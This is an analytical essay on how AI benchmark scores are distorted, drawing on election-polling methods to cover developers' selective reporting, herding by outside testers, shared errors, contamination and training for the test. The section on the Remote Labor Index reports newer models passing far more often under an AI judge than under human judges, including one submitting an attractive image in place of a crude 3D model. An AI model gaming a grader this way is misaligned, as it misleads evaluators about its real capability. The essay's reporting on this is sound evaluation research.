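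5 × √(2/π) ≈ 4.0 points.

Publishing only the best quarter of its results gives a model a lead of 6.4 points, and leaving out only the worst tenth gives it a lead of one point. An outside tester who reruns the published benchmarks will get the same scores, so every matched pair of developer and outside scores will have a gap of zero. Indexes such as Epoch AI's adjust for how hard each benchmark is, but not for a developer choosing benchmarks where its model does unusually well.

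CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, gives an idea of how much this can matter. CAISI found that on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop any because of their results.

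The suite has nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores below are CAISI's own, in percent.

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | −1 |
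| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | −17 |

On the first six benchmarks, the two models are nearly level, with averages of 87.8 for V4 and 87.2 for Opus 4.6. On the last three, V4 averages 40.7 and Opus 56.3. Over all nine, V4 is 4.8 points behind, but publishing only the top five rows would show it ahead by 1.8 points. This shift of 6.6 points is larger than the one in the calculation above because V4's lead varies more between benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

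This doesn't prove that DeepSeek chose its benchmarks because of their results, since the six-month difference between the two comparisons could come partly or entirely from how DeepSeek trained V4. CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks as held-out, meaning that developers haven't seen the tasks. These are PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. V4 trails furthest on these two. It may have done better on public benchmarks because DeepSeek trained it on similar tasks, or on the questions themselves.

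### Objections to CAISI's suite

Fixing a suite in advance prevents selection by result, but somebody still has to choose the benchmarks and their weights. CAISI gives each domain equal weight. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, while mathematics has three, so the three benchmarks on which V4 does worst carry half the total weight of the nine benchmarks. Weighting domains equally, rather than benchmarks, increases V4's deficit in a simple average of scores from 4.8 points to 7.7. CAISI fits a capability model instead of averaging scores, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. Both weightings are reasonable, but V4 would look better if the benchmarks were weighted equally.

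CAISI built two of the three benchmarks itself, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of 285 hacking challenges). It hadn't yet described PortBench in detail when it published the evaluation, so outsiders couldn't judge whether its tasks were fair. It ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score from those. CAISI also ran the models in a generic agent harness, which may suit some of them better than others. But it used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result, so a faulty installation is unlikely.

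CAISI's presentation is selective in one chart, which contrasts the two sets of benchmarks but includes, from CAISI's set, only those on which V4 lags behind American models. The eight-month estimate doesn't depend on this chart, and the report's main table gives all nine results.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes another of CAISI's conclusions, that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly constant gap. The article also says that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda, but gives no evidence that this affected the results. The objection doesn't refute the eight-month estimate, because the two indexes could show the same lag for V4 and still show different trends.

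V4's position therefore depends partly on reasonable choices about weights, and eight months is one of several possible estimates. But the weights don't explain why V4 matches Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks and falls 14 to 17 points behind on the other three. Someone who read only DeepSeek's report couldn't have known about those results.

### Epoch AI's test for gaming

CAISI looked at one model, while Ho and colleagues checked whether models in general look more capable on the benchmarks that developers publicise. They counted a benchmark as publicised if at least one of eight large developers had ever reported a score on it. Unpublicised benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the study used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, comparing nine publicised ones with ten others.

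They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. To put both estimates on the same scale, they added one benchmark from one group to the other, and they repeated the analysis with a different shared benchmark each time. On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, or two months, but at the long-run rate in their paper, 0.55 units a year, it would be about two and a half months.

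To see whether chance could explain the difference, they randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each shared benchmark and measured the gap each time. Random groups often differed by as much as the real ones. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the test gave no significant evidence of gaming.

But a test with so few benchmarks could easily miss a large effect. If a gap of 0.12 has a p-value of 0.22, its standard error is about 0.10 units for a two-sided test or 0.16 for a one-sided test. The true gap would have to be about 0.27 or 0.39 units, respectively, to give an 80% chance of a significant result, which is six to eight months of progress. The test might therefore have missed a six-month difference like the one CAISI found for V4, even if every model had one.

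The way Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks also makes selective reporting hard to see. If OpenAI publicises the benchmarks that suit its models and Google publicises those that suit Gemini, both sets go into the publicised group and their advantages partly cancel out. The group also includes FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI ran itself, so no developer could have withheld a poor score on them.

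Gaming that is equally common everywhere would be even harder to find, because it would mostly appear in the fit as lower difficulty for the publicised benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the study and employs two of its five authors, although the direction of the result (a small gap in favour of publicised benchmarks) gives no particular reason to suspect them. The test provides useful evidence against very large differences between models' results on the two groups of benchmarks, but little evidence about differences of a few months.

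### Tests that nobody hears about

When a developer reports results for only some benchmarks, outsiders can often run the missing ones themselves. They can't do this for an internal test that the developer never disclosed, because they don't know it exists. The same problem affects unpublished safety results.

Suppose a developer publishes a comparison with a rival only when its own model scores higher, and the measured lead has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The table shows what readers would see for three sizes of true lead.

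| True lead | Share of tests published | Average published lead |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 16% | +1.6 points |
| 0 | 50% | +2.4 points |
| +3 points | 84% | +3.9 points |

The true lead changes by six points from the first row to the last, but the average published lead changes by only 2.3. A model that is really three points behind appears to be ahead. The share of tests published indicates the true lead much better, but readers can calculate it only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

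A developer that leaves a well-known benchmark out of its launch table may have done badly on it, or may never have run it. Developers' choices of benchmarks overlap so little that a missing score is normal, so the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How forecasters treat campaigns' own polls

Election forecasters have long dealt with selective release, because political campaigns commission private polls and publish only some of them. According to Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, the published ones favor the sponsor's candidate by an average of about three points in presidential races and somewhat more in races for Congress and lower offices. In an extreme case, a campaign poll published before the 2014 Republican primary in a Virginia district had Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, ahead by 34 points, but he lost by 11.

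Selection is one cause of the lean. A campaign that polls every week will get better results in some weeks by chance, and it can share those. It can also calculate the result under several assumptions about who will vote and release the most favourable version. But private polls can lean even before anyone selects them. After the 2012 election, a reporter gained access to Mitt Romney's internal polls, which overstated his support by almost five points on average. Public polls that year also favoured him too much, but by less. Silver Bulletin suggests that campaign staff tend to be true believers, and that pollsters don't like to bring a candidate bad news. An AI company's evaluation team may face similar pressure, so its unpublished results may also be biased.

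For a sponsored poll, forecasters therefore replace the usual prior of zero in the shrinkage formula with a lean towards the sponsor's side. Silver Bulletin starts with a lean of about 1.7 points for polls that ask which party people will support for Congress. Suppose a firm's first poll is four points more favourable to its sponsor than the average. Using the standard deviations from the textbook example, the forecaster would correct it by 2.6 points, compared with 1.5 for a neutral firm. If that first poll matched the average, the forecaster would still move it 1.1 points against the sponsor. After ten polls that matched the average, the correction would shrink to 0.2 points.

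Silver Bulletin also leaves partisan polls out of the average it uses as a baseline for the others, so releasing many partisan polls can't shift that baseline. It also treats some supposedly neutral firms as partisan. Trafalgar Group and Rasmussen Reports are among them because they have worked with Republican campaigns without fully disclosing it.

The Economist's 2024 model estimates sponsors' lean from the current campaign's polls. As Han and colleagues describe it, the model adds a number η to the predicted result of a poll with a Democratic sponsor, subtracts η if the sponsor is Republican, and leaves other polls unadjusted. The prior for η is an exponential distribution, which allows only positive values and makes small ones the most likely. A sponsor's lean can therefore be close to zero but cannot favor the other side. The model works on the logit scale, where an η of 0.06 changes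 a candidate's share by about 1.5 points in a close race, and the lead by about three. Both parties' polls have the same η, so polls from either side inform the estimate for both.

In an index of AI capabilities, the own-model effect would serve the same purpose as the sponsor term. It would correct for lucky runs and favourable harnesses, but not for the choice of benchmarks.

This kind of choice distorts polling averages less, because forecasters estimate each race separately. If a campaign polls ten states and releases only the two best results, the forecaster compares each with other polls of the same state, and the eight missing polls don't distort the estimates for the other states. Readers of benchmark scores usually want to know how capable a model is overall, and judging that from the benchmarks its developer chose to publish is like estimating the national vote from the campaign's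 two best states.

### Funnel plots

Scientists have a similar problem because researchers and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Statisticians have developed ways to detect and correct for these missing studies when they combine results in a meta-analysis.

The simplest method is the funnel plot, a chart with each study's estimated effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Large studies cluster around the true effect and small ones scatter widely to both sides, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the wide end is empty. Analysts can then fit a line through the points, extend it to a standard error of zero, where there would be no random sampling error, and use the effect at that point as the corrected estimate.

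The method assumes that selection works mainly through luck, because small studies look impressive only when their errors are lucky, while large ones are published anyway. This assumption fails for benchmarks because a model's real lead also varies between them, with a standard deviation of five points in the earlier example. If only the better half of results is published, the average lead rises by 4.0 points on benchmarks with thousands of questions and almost no sampling error, and by 5.6 points on small benchmarks with a standard error of five points. The funnel plot would lean slightly, and extending the line to a standard error of zero would remove the 1.6-point difference but leave the other four points of bias.

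Something other than selective reporting could also make the funnel lopsided. Some of the smallest benchmarks, such as competition mathematics and FrontierMath's top tier, are also among the hardest. If a developer's models are especially good at hard mathematics, their leads will be largest on small benchmarks, even if the developer publishes every result.

### Selection models

A selection model describes explicitly how likely a result is to be published. Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy set out an influential version in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019). If f(x) is how often studies produce the result x, and p(x) is the probability that such a result gets published, then the results that readers see follow

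published results ∝ p(x) × f(x).

Once analysts know p, they can correct for the selection. If unimpressive results are only a fifth as likely to be published as impressive ones, analysts count each published unimpressive result five times. A literature with 50 impressive and 10 unimpressive results would then have a corrected count of 50 of each.

Andrews and Kasy estimate p in two ways. The first compares large and small studies, as a funnel plot does, and assumes that a study's size is unrelated to the true effect. The second uses replications, in which another team repeats published studies and reports the results whatever they are. If the replications are as precise as the originals and there is no selection, an impressive original with an unimpressive replication should be as common as the reverse, because the order of the two results is random. If there are 30 pairs of the first kind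 and 6 of the second, unimpressive originals were about a fifth as likely to be published as impressive ones.

Matched pairs look like replications, so an analyst could try the second approach on AI scores. A result might count as "impressive" if the developer's model beats the best rival. The analyst would count how often the developer reports a win that the outside tester doesn't find, and how often the reverse happens. But several of the approach's assumptions would fail.

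A replication has to measure the same thing as the original. If developers use better harnesses than outside testers, they will report more wins even if they publish every result, and the model's estimate of selection will wrongly include the effect of the harness. The estimate therefore requires pairs that used the same harness, and few of the 180 pairs that Reuel and colleagues found are likely to qualify.

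The model also works only if the rule for what gets published is stable. Many scientific fields have a conventional threshold for statistical significance, and researchers can see which results fall on either side of it. A developer may instead publish the scores that beat a rival's latest model, a threshold that changes every few weeks, or the scores that fit the theme of the launch. Selection models also usually treat each study separately, but developers choose the scores in a launch table together, so one benchmark's chance of appearing depends on the others.

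The correction also requires some unimpressive results to be published. If a developer never publishes a comparison that it loses, the analyst has no published losses to represent the missing ones and can only guess how many there are from an assumed shape for f. Launch tables do contain some losses, which helps, but a developer may include a few narrow losses for credibility and withhold the large ones.

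Finally, replication can detect selective reporting only when the selected results were lucky. If a developer picks benchmarks that really suit its model, an outside tester will find the same wins, and a selection model based on replications would estimate that no correction is needed.

Medical researchers reduce the problem by registering trials before they start, so anyone can see which trials have no reported results. AI developers could similarly announce, before they test a model, which benchmarks they will run and how many attempts and variants they will allow. Readers would then know what share of the planned tests was published and could treat a missing score as evidence.

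## Testing whether published results are suspiciously alike

A register of planned tests would show which results a developer withheld, but not whether an outside tester had adjusted its own result to match the developer's. Such an adjustment shrinks the gap between their scores and makes the developer look more accurate than it is. Poll analysts call this herding, and they look for it by checking whether published results differ less than they would by chance alone.

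### The dispersion test

Suppose five firms each poll 1,000 people in the same week and put a candidate at 49%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 51%. Each poll has a standard error of about 1.6 points. To test whether the polls are too close together, an analyst adds up their squared distances from the average, each divided by the squared standard error:

Q = Σ (result − average)² / (standard error)²

Here Q is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 2.5, or 0.8. If the polls are independent and differ only by sampling error, Q averages one less than the number of polls, which is 4 here. Under the chi-squared distribution, the chance of a Q of 0.8 or lower is about 6%. Five honest polls could easily be this close by luck, but luck would be hard to accept as the explanation if 50 polls were this close.

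House effects and real changes in opinion both raise Q, so a low Q is stronger evidence of herding than the calculation suggests. But a normal Q doesn't rule out herding, because house effects may have hidden it.

Jackman used simulation to run this test on the 2019 Australian election. He measured the standard deviation of the polls from the last few days before the vote. He then simulated a result for each poll, using its real sample size and assuming that opinion had stayed at one level, such as the election result. He rounded these results as the pollsters had, because rounding makes identical figures more common. After repeating this many times, he counted how often the simulated polls were more spread out than the real ones. He also varied how many days of polls he included.

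The real polls were much too close together on both the Coalition's first-preference vote and the two-party figure. Ipsos seemed to be the only firm that didn't follow the others. The polls also missed the result badly, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

### 249 polls of seven close states

Nate Silver used a simpler test a few days before the 2024 US election. His post, quoted in emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters*, counts 249 polls of the seven swing states with at least some interviews in October. In 193 of them (78%), Trump and Harris were within 2.5 points of each other. The median poll had 800 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about six points on the lead. Even if the candidates were exactly tied in every state, Silver expected only about 55% of the polls (137) to be this close. He put the odds against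 getting 193 at 9.5 trillion to one, a figure that Hot Air (2024) presented as near-proof of herding. In Wisconsin, 92% of the polls were within 2.5 points, according to *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024).

Pollsters can herd without meaning to deceive anyone. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* describes a team that gets an odd result, worries that its sample is faulty and rechecks its assumptions. The team might decide that women will make up 54% of voters rather than 52%, a change that is easy to justify and moves the result.

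But Silver's odds assume that each poll is a simple random sample, and modern polls aren't. Prospect's *US election pollsters weren’t as far off as people think* (2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary election in Narnia, where everyone in the north votes for the Lion and everyone in the south for the Witch. A pollster who takes half the sample from each region will get exactly the right answer every time. American voters were almost that predictable in 2024. In the polls that gave a breakdown, more than 90% of Trump's 2020 voters still supported him, and more than 90% of Biden's supported Harris.

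In *Herding, or judgment?*, Sam Wang (2024) simulated a less extreme case. In his electorate, 45% of voters lean Democratic and vote for the Democrat with probability 0.9, 45% lean Republican and vote for the Democrat with probability 0.1, and the other 10% are evenly split. When he weighted each sample to the correct mix of groups, the results were much less spread out.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Weighting removes the luck in how many people from each group answer the poll, and leaves only the luck in how the members of each group vote. In Wang's example, this reduces the variance per respondent from 0.25 to

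0.45 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.106.

The table applies this to a poll of 800 people in a tied race. The last two rows assume an electorate split equally between past Trump and Biden voters.

| Weighting | Standard error of the lead | Polls within 2.5 points of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 52% |
| Wang's three groups | 2.3 points | 72% |
| Past vote, if 90% stay loyal | 2.1 points | 76% |
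| Past vote, if 95% stay loyal | 1.5 points | 90% |

Silver's 78% is well within this range. The calculation favors the pollsters too much in some ways, because it assumes that they all weighted by past vote, that every voter had voted in 2020, and that the states were exactly tied. Some herding is therefore still possible, but the odds of trillions to one come from assuming the wrong kind of poll.

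A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research later examined the question with better data in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). It found that in swing-state polls from the last two weeks, the standard deviation of the leads within each state averaged 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016.

They tested for copying by comparing each poll with other firms' polls from the week before its release and from the week after. A firm can only copy polls that are already public, so a copier's results should be closer to the earlier polls. Overall, results were no closer to the earlier polls than to the later ones. Only one firm's were significantly closer to the earlier polls, which could be chance. The test is weak when opinion is stable, as it was in 2024, because the averages before and after a poll are then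 nearly the same, and a firm that copied the earlier average would match the later one too.

Their other test is more convincing. They weighted the raw data from about 50 polls by a single method, using demographics and 2020 vote. This reduced the standard deviation of the polls' errors from about 7.5 points to about 4. With the pollsters' own weights it was 4.8, so the pollsters' results were no closer together than the single method made them. In one set of these polls, demographic weighting alone also reduced the standard deviation to about 4, so weighting by past vote may not be the main reason for the narrow spread.

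Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* still accuses pollsters of herding. It attributes part of the polls' good performance to the practice and names Ann Selzer as the exception. Selzer's final Iowa poll had Harris ahead by three points, and Trump won the state by 13. Publishing an outlier is honest, but the outlier can still be wrong. The reason to publish it is that an average needs independent results, and a copied poll adds nothing to the average.

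Part of this dispute can't be settled from the spread of results. A pollster who adopts a new weighting method because the old one gave an implausible answer is using judgement and also moving towards the consensus, and, as Sam Wang says, the two are hard to tell apart.

### Working towards the developer's score

The test for herding makes sense only for repeated measurements of the same model on the same benchmark. Different models should get different scores, so the spread across models can't be used to detect herding. An analyst has to remove copied scores before running the test.

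Outside testers have good reason to compare their results with the developer's. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some companies returned empty or cut-off answers. One didn't receive the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Comparing results with a published score is often the quickest way to notice such a fault. The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, a public library of benchmark code, says the maintainers expect a benchmark to have existing results for at least one leading model, so that they can check that a new implementation performs similarly. CAISI likewise checked its own setup by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score.

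This makes the two results dependent even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a developer overstates its model's score by three points, and an outsider's score varies between setups with a standard deviation of two points. The outsider accepts any score at most two points below the developer's. If the score is lower, the outsider assumes there is a bug, changes the setup and tries again. This takes about three attempts on average, and the published score is on average only 0.7 points below the developer's. With an honest developer, the same rule produces a score that is on average 0.6 points above the developer's. The three-point difference in bias between the two developers therefore appears as only 1.3 points, and an analyst who estimates developers' bias from such gaps will correct for less than half of it.

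The problem affects only the benchmark used for the check. CAISI's GPQA Diamond score is poor evidence about whether DeepSeek exaggerates its score on that benchmark, because CAISI would presumably have kept looking for faults if the scores hadn't matched. But CAISI had no DeepSeek figure to aim for on its own unpublished benchmark, PortBench. A tester can therefore calibrate on one benchmark, keep the setup unchanged and treat only the other scores as independent. However, a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond can't reveal faults in the tools an agent uses, so CAISI's check is little evidence about its setup for agent benchmarks.

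Testers can also look for bugs without looking at the score, because empty answers, timeouts and cut-off responses show up in the logs whether the score is high or low. If a tester fixes these in every run, not just in runs with disappointing scores, the fixes won't pull its results towards the developer's.

### The eight GPQA Diamond gaps

Epoch AI's comparison of eight models allows a small trial of the dispersion test. The test divides each gap between the developer's score and Epoch AI's by Epoch AI's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The sum is 3.05. If the developers had no bias and the standard errors described how far the scores should differ, the sum would average 8, one for each model, because the test measures the gaps from zero rather than from their own average. The chance of a sum this low is about 7%. Without Mistral, whose score came from an outside evaluator,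 the sum is 2.05, compared with an expected average of 7, and the chance is about 4%.

The standard errors cover only Epoch AI's scores. If the developers' scores had independent errors of the same size, the gaps should vary more, and the sum would fall to 1.5. The chance of a sum that low is under 1%, which looks like good evidence of herding.

The innocent explanation is that both parties used the same 198 questions, so luck in which questions were chosen largely cancels out when their scores are compared. If the setups match, the remaining difference comes from variation in the model's answers from run to run. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise and found that a simple formula for how difficulty varies between questions fits many benchmarks well. Under this formula, variation in answers accounts for half the variance of a single run's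 score.

Averaging several runs further reduces the half of the variance that comes from variation in a model's answers. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-5, which scored 84.5%, the variance of a single run is about 6.6 squared points, of which 3.3 comes from variation in answers. Averaging 16 runs reduces this 3.3 to 0.2. If OpenAI ran the test once, the variance of the gap between its score and Epoch's is 3.3 + 0.2, and the standard error is 1.9 points. If OpenAI also averaged 16 runs, the standard error is 0.6 points.

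The table repeats the test for all eight models under different assumptions. The normal value of the sum is always 8.

| Assumption | Sum for the eight gaps | Chance of a sum this low or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Only Epoch AI's stated error counts | 3.05 | 7% |
| Both scores have independent errors of that size | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| Same questions, developer ran the test once | 4.2 | 16% |
| Same questions, developer averaged 4 runs | 14.4 | 93% |
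| Same questions, developer averaged 16 runs | 35.9 | Over 99.9% |

The scores are close, but not suspiciously so, if each developer ran the test once. If each averaged 16 runs, the scores are much too far apart for chance alone, and differences in setup or some exaggeration must have contributed. The same eight gaps can look like herding or real disagreement depending on the number of runs, which developers rarely publish. Epoch AI's stated errors are also larger than Wang's formula implies for an average of 16 runs, so answers to these questions may vary less between runs than the formula assumes. In that case, the last three sums should be even higher.

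Epoch AI's methods also give it little opportunity to herd. It uses the same prompt for every model, with each model's default temperature. It has also published at least one large mismatch, for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of three points, and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. Adding that pair to the first row of the table would raise the sum from 3.05 to 14.2, compared with an expected 9 for nine pairs. The pair isn't a fair addition, because Epoch AI cited it as an example of disagreement, but an evaluator that adjusted its results to match developers' would be unlikely to publish a ten-point gap.

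### Data for a fair test

A fair test wouldn't need many matched pairs. If calibration halved the normal spread of the gaps, eight pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 40 pairs. These figures assume the analyst knows the normal spread, which is harder than getting enough pairs.

To work out how much the scores should differ by chance, the analyst needs the number of runs behind each score and, ideally, a record of which questions the model got right in each run. Final scores alone give a much less reliable estimate. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Sida Wang found that an estimate of run-to-run variance based on the five final scores was about 500 times as variable as one based on the individual answers. Temperature also matters because it affects how much the answers vary. On CRUXEval, a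 test of reasoning about code, variation in answers was the larger source of noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller one at 0.2. Both parties must also have used the same harness, because differences between harnesses widen the gaps between scores and can hide copying.

Even a correct estimate of the spread can't show how two scores came to agree. For that, testers would have to save their first complete score before comparing it with the developer's, then log each later change to the setup and its effect. An analyst could then compare the testers' first scores with the ones they published to see how much they had changed. The task force's before-and-after comparison would also work here, and better than it did for polls. Testers with early access to a model could finish before the developer announced its score, with nothing to copy. An analyst could compare the gaps between their scores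 and the developer's with the gaps for testers who started after the launch.

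## Errors that every developer shares

The corrections so far compare one organisation's results with another's, so they can't reveal an error that every organisation makes. AI developers and outside testers can make the same errors, mostly because they use the same questions.

### Shared errors in US polls

Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, estimated shared errors in presidential polls from 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020. Like Jackman's, their model uses a random walk that ends at the official result, but it estimates one error common to all polls of a race instead of a house effect for each firm. They found that polls overstated the Democrats' share of the two-party vote by about two percentage points in the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. This put the margin between the parties off by about four points, because every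 point added to one party's share comes off the other's.

The random walk keeps the model from mistaking a change in voters' opinions for polling error. In Florida in 2016, opinion moved towards Trump late in the campaign, and the last polls were fairly accurate. When Tierney and Volfovsky added earlier polls, two simpler models estimated with increasing confidence that the polls had overstated Clinton's support. The random-walk model avoided this mistake by giving most weight to the late polls. A model that assumed opinion changes in a straight line produced errors about 10% more extreme in presidential races and 25% more extreme in Senate races.

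The direction of the error can change between elections. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff, who writes that polls underestimated Trump by about three points on average in 2016 and again in 2024. In the 2026 midterms, they underestimated the Democrats by about five points on the national lead. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, considers this the larger failure. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final polling averages with preliminary counts in individual races and found errors of more than nine points. The averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race.

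A forecaster who had learned from 2016 and 2024 to take three points off the Democrats' lead would have cut their nine-point polling lead in 2026 to six. The Democrats won by 14 points, so the correction would have increased the forecast's error from five points to eight.

The causes of the error also change from one election to the next, so solving one election's problem doesn't protect pollsters in the next. In the last week before the 2016 election, 5.1% of respondents in national polls were undecided, compared with 2.7% to 3.9% in the previous three elections. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* attributes a sizeable part of the extra bias in 2016 to undecided voters. Morris attributes most of the 2026 error to turnout. The people in most high-quality samples looked politically representative, but the pollsters' models wrongly predicted which of them would vote.

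### Why more polls don't help

Han and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the size of a shared error from one election's polls. Forecasters can learn how large such errors tend to be only from past elections. Because the direction of the error changes between elections, The Economist's model assumes an average error of zero and widens its intervals. It also assumes errors in different states are correlated, so a miss in Wisconsin makes a similar one in Michigan more likely.

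A simple example shows how much difference the wider interval makes. Suppose each poll questions 1,000 people, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points on a candidate's share, and all polls in an election share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. For an average of n polls,

variance of the average = 2² + 1.6²/n.

More polls shrink only the second term.

| Polls averaged | 95% interval from sampling error alone | 95% interval with the shared error | How often the narrow interval contains the true share |
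|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.0 points | 78% |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±4.0 | 37% |
| 100 | ±0.3 | ±3.9 | 12% |

With ten polls, the narrow interval is a quarter of the width it should be, and it misses the true value almost two times in three. If the polls average 52% for a candidate in a two-way race, a forecaster who ignores the shared error will give that candidate a better than 99.9% chance of winning, when the right figure is about 83%.

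Even the 83% figure assumes that the shared error is zero on average. If polls lean one point towards this candidate on average, the chance falls to 69%. Han and colleagues tried a change of about this size on their model, using the polls available two weeks before the 2016 election. They found that a headline figure such as an 80% chance of victory can be highly sensitive to such a change.

Adding benchmarks to an index of AI capabilities reduces the errors specific to each benchmark, but not the errors they share. An uncertainty interval that leaves out the shared errors will be too narrow, and more so as the index grows.

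### Test questions in training data

Contamination means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, separate contamination that all models share from contamination that favours some of them. They compared each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to paraphrased versions. A model with the necessary skill should do equally well on both, but one that has memorised a question should do better on the original.

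Xiao and Cheng first tried the method on models whose training was known. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after a correction for the paraphrases being harder. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no real difference. Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models twice, once by each wording. The two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places.

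This is good news for rankings, but it leaves the size of any shared contamination unknown. To correct for the difficulty of the paraphrases, Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap they found for a Llama 2 model, which they assumed was clean. On HellaSwag, clean base models did about 21 points better on the original wording. They attribute this to the paraphrases being harder, but if Llama 2 had also seen some of the questions, the subtraction would remove the effect of that contamination too. After the subtraction, the median gap among the public models was zero. The data therefore don't establish the claim in the paper's title that contamination raises scores across the board.

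They also considered comparing models trained before and after a benchmark came out. In one collection of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no earlier model for comparison. All the public models in the main analysis date from about 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models, which are trained on far more data and in different ways.

In a more recent check by Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), GPT-6 Astra played the video game Slay the Spire, which is almost ten years old, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its games of the original and 35% of its games of the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, though, and top human players win an estimated 95% of their games there, compared with 85% in the original. On the logit scale, the sequel is easier by 1.2 for the human players and by 1.0 for Astra.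 Prior knowledge of the original may therefore have helped Astra a little, but it can't explain most of the result.

Contamination also affects some questions more than others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear in training data, so the useful information is increasingly in a few hard ones. The paper doesn't quantify this, but the effect on precision could be large. If only 40 of a benchmark's 200 questions still separate the leading models, and a model solves half of those, its score on them has a standard error of 8 points.

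### Training for the test, and judging it

A developer can also raise its model's scores by training it on many questions similar to those in the test, even if the model never sees the test questions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching to the SAT, a US college admissions test.

The effect of training for the test is hard to measure, because a test in an unfamiliar format usually requires somewhat different skills as well. Training for the test could explain DeepSeek V4's weaker results on held-out tasks, but so could several other factors. If all developers train for the same popular formats, comparing their models won't reveal the effect.

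A related error, in which newer models get better at satisfying an automated grader, has been measured more clearly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps, that clients had paid professionals to complete. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a trial in which an AI judge replaced the human ones. The researchers adjusted the AI judge until its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human judges' 3.3%, then used it on two newer models.

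| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost as people did, but it made progress since the older systems look much faster than it was. An analyst who compared only current models would have seen little wrong with its scores. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software.

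### Faulty questions

Wrong answer keys and ambiguous tasks usually push scores down. If 10% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys, a model that solves 90% of valid questions will score about 81%, and one that solves 80% will score about 72%. The difference between the models also shrinks, from 10 points to about 9.

Such faults are common even in carefully made benchmarks, as Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath showed. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of eight more benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that one passed, three were flawed, and four lacked enough information to judge. The benchmarks aren't a random sample, so these numbers don't give the share of all benchmarks that are faulty.

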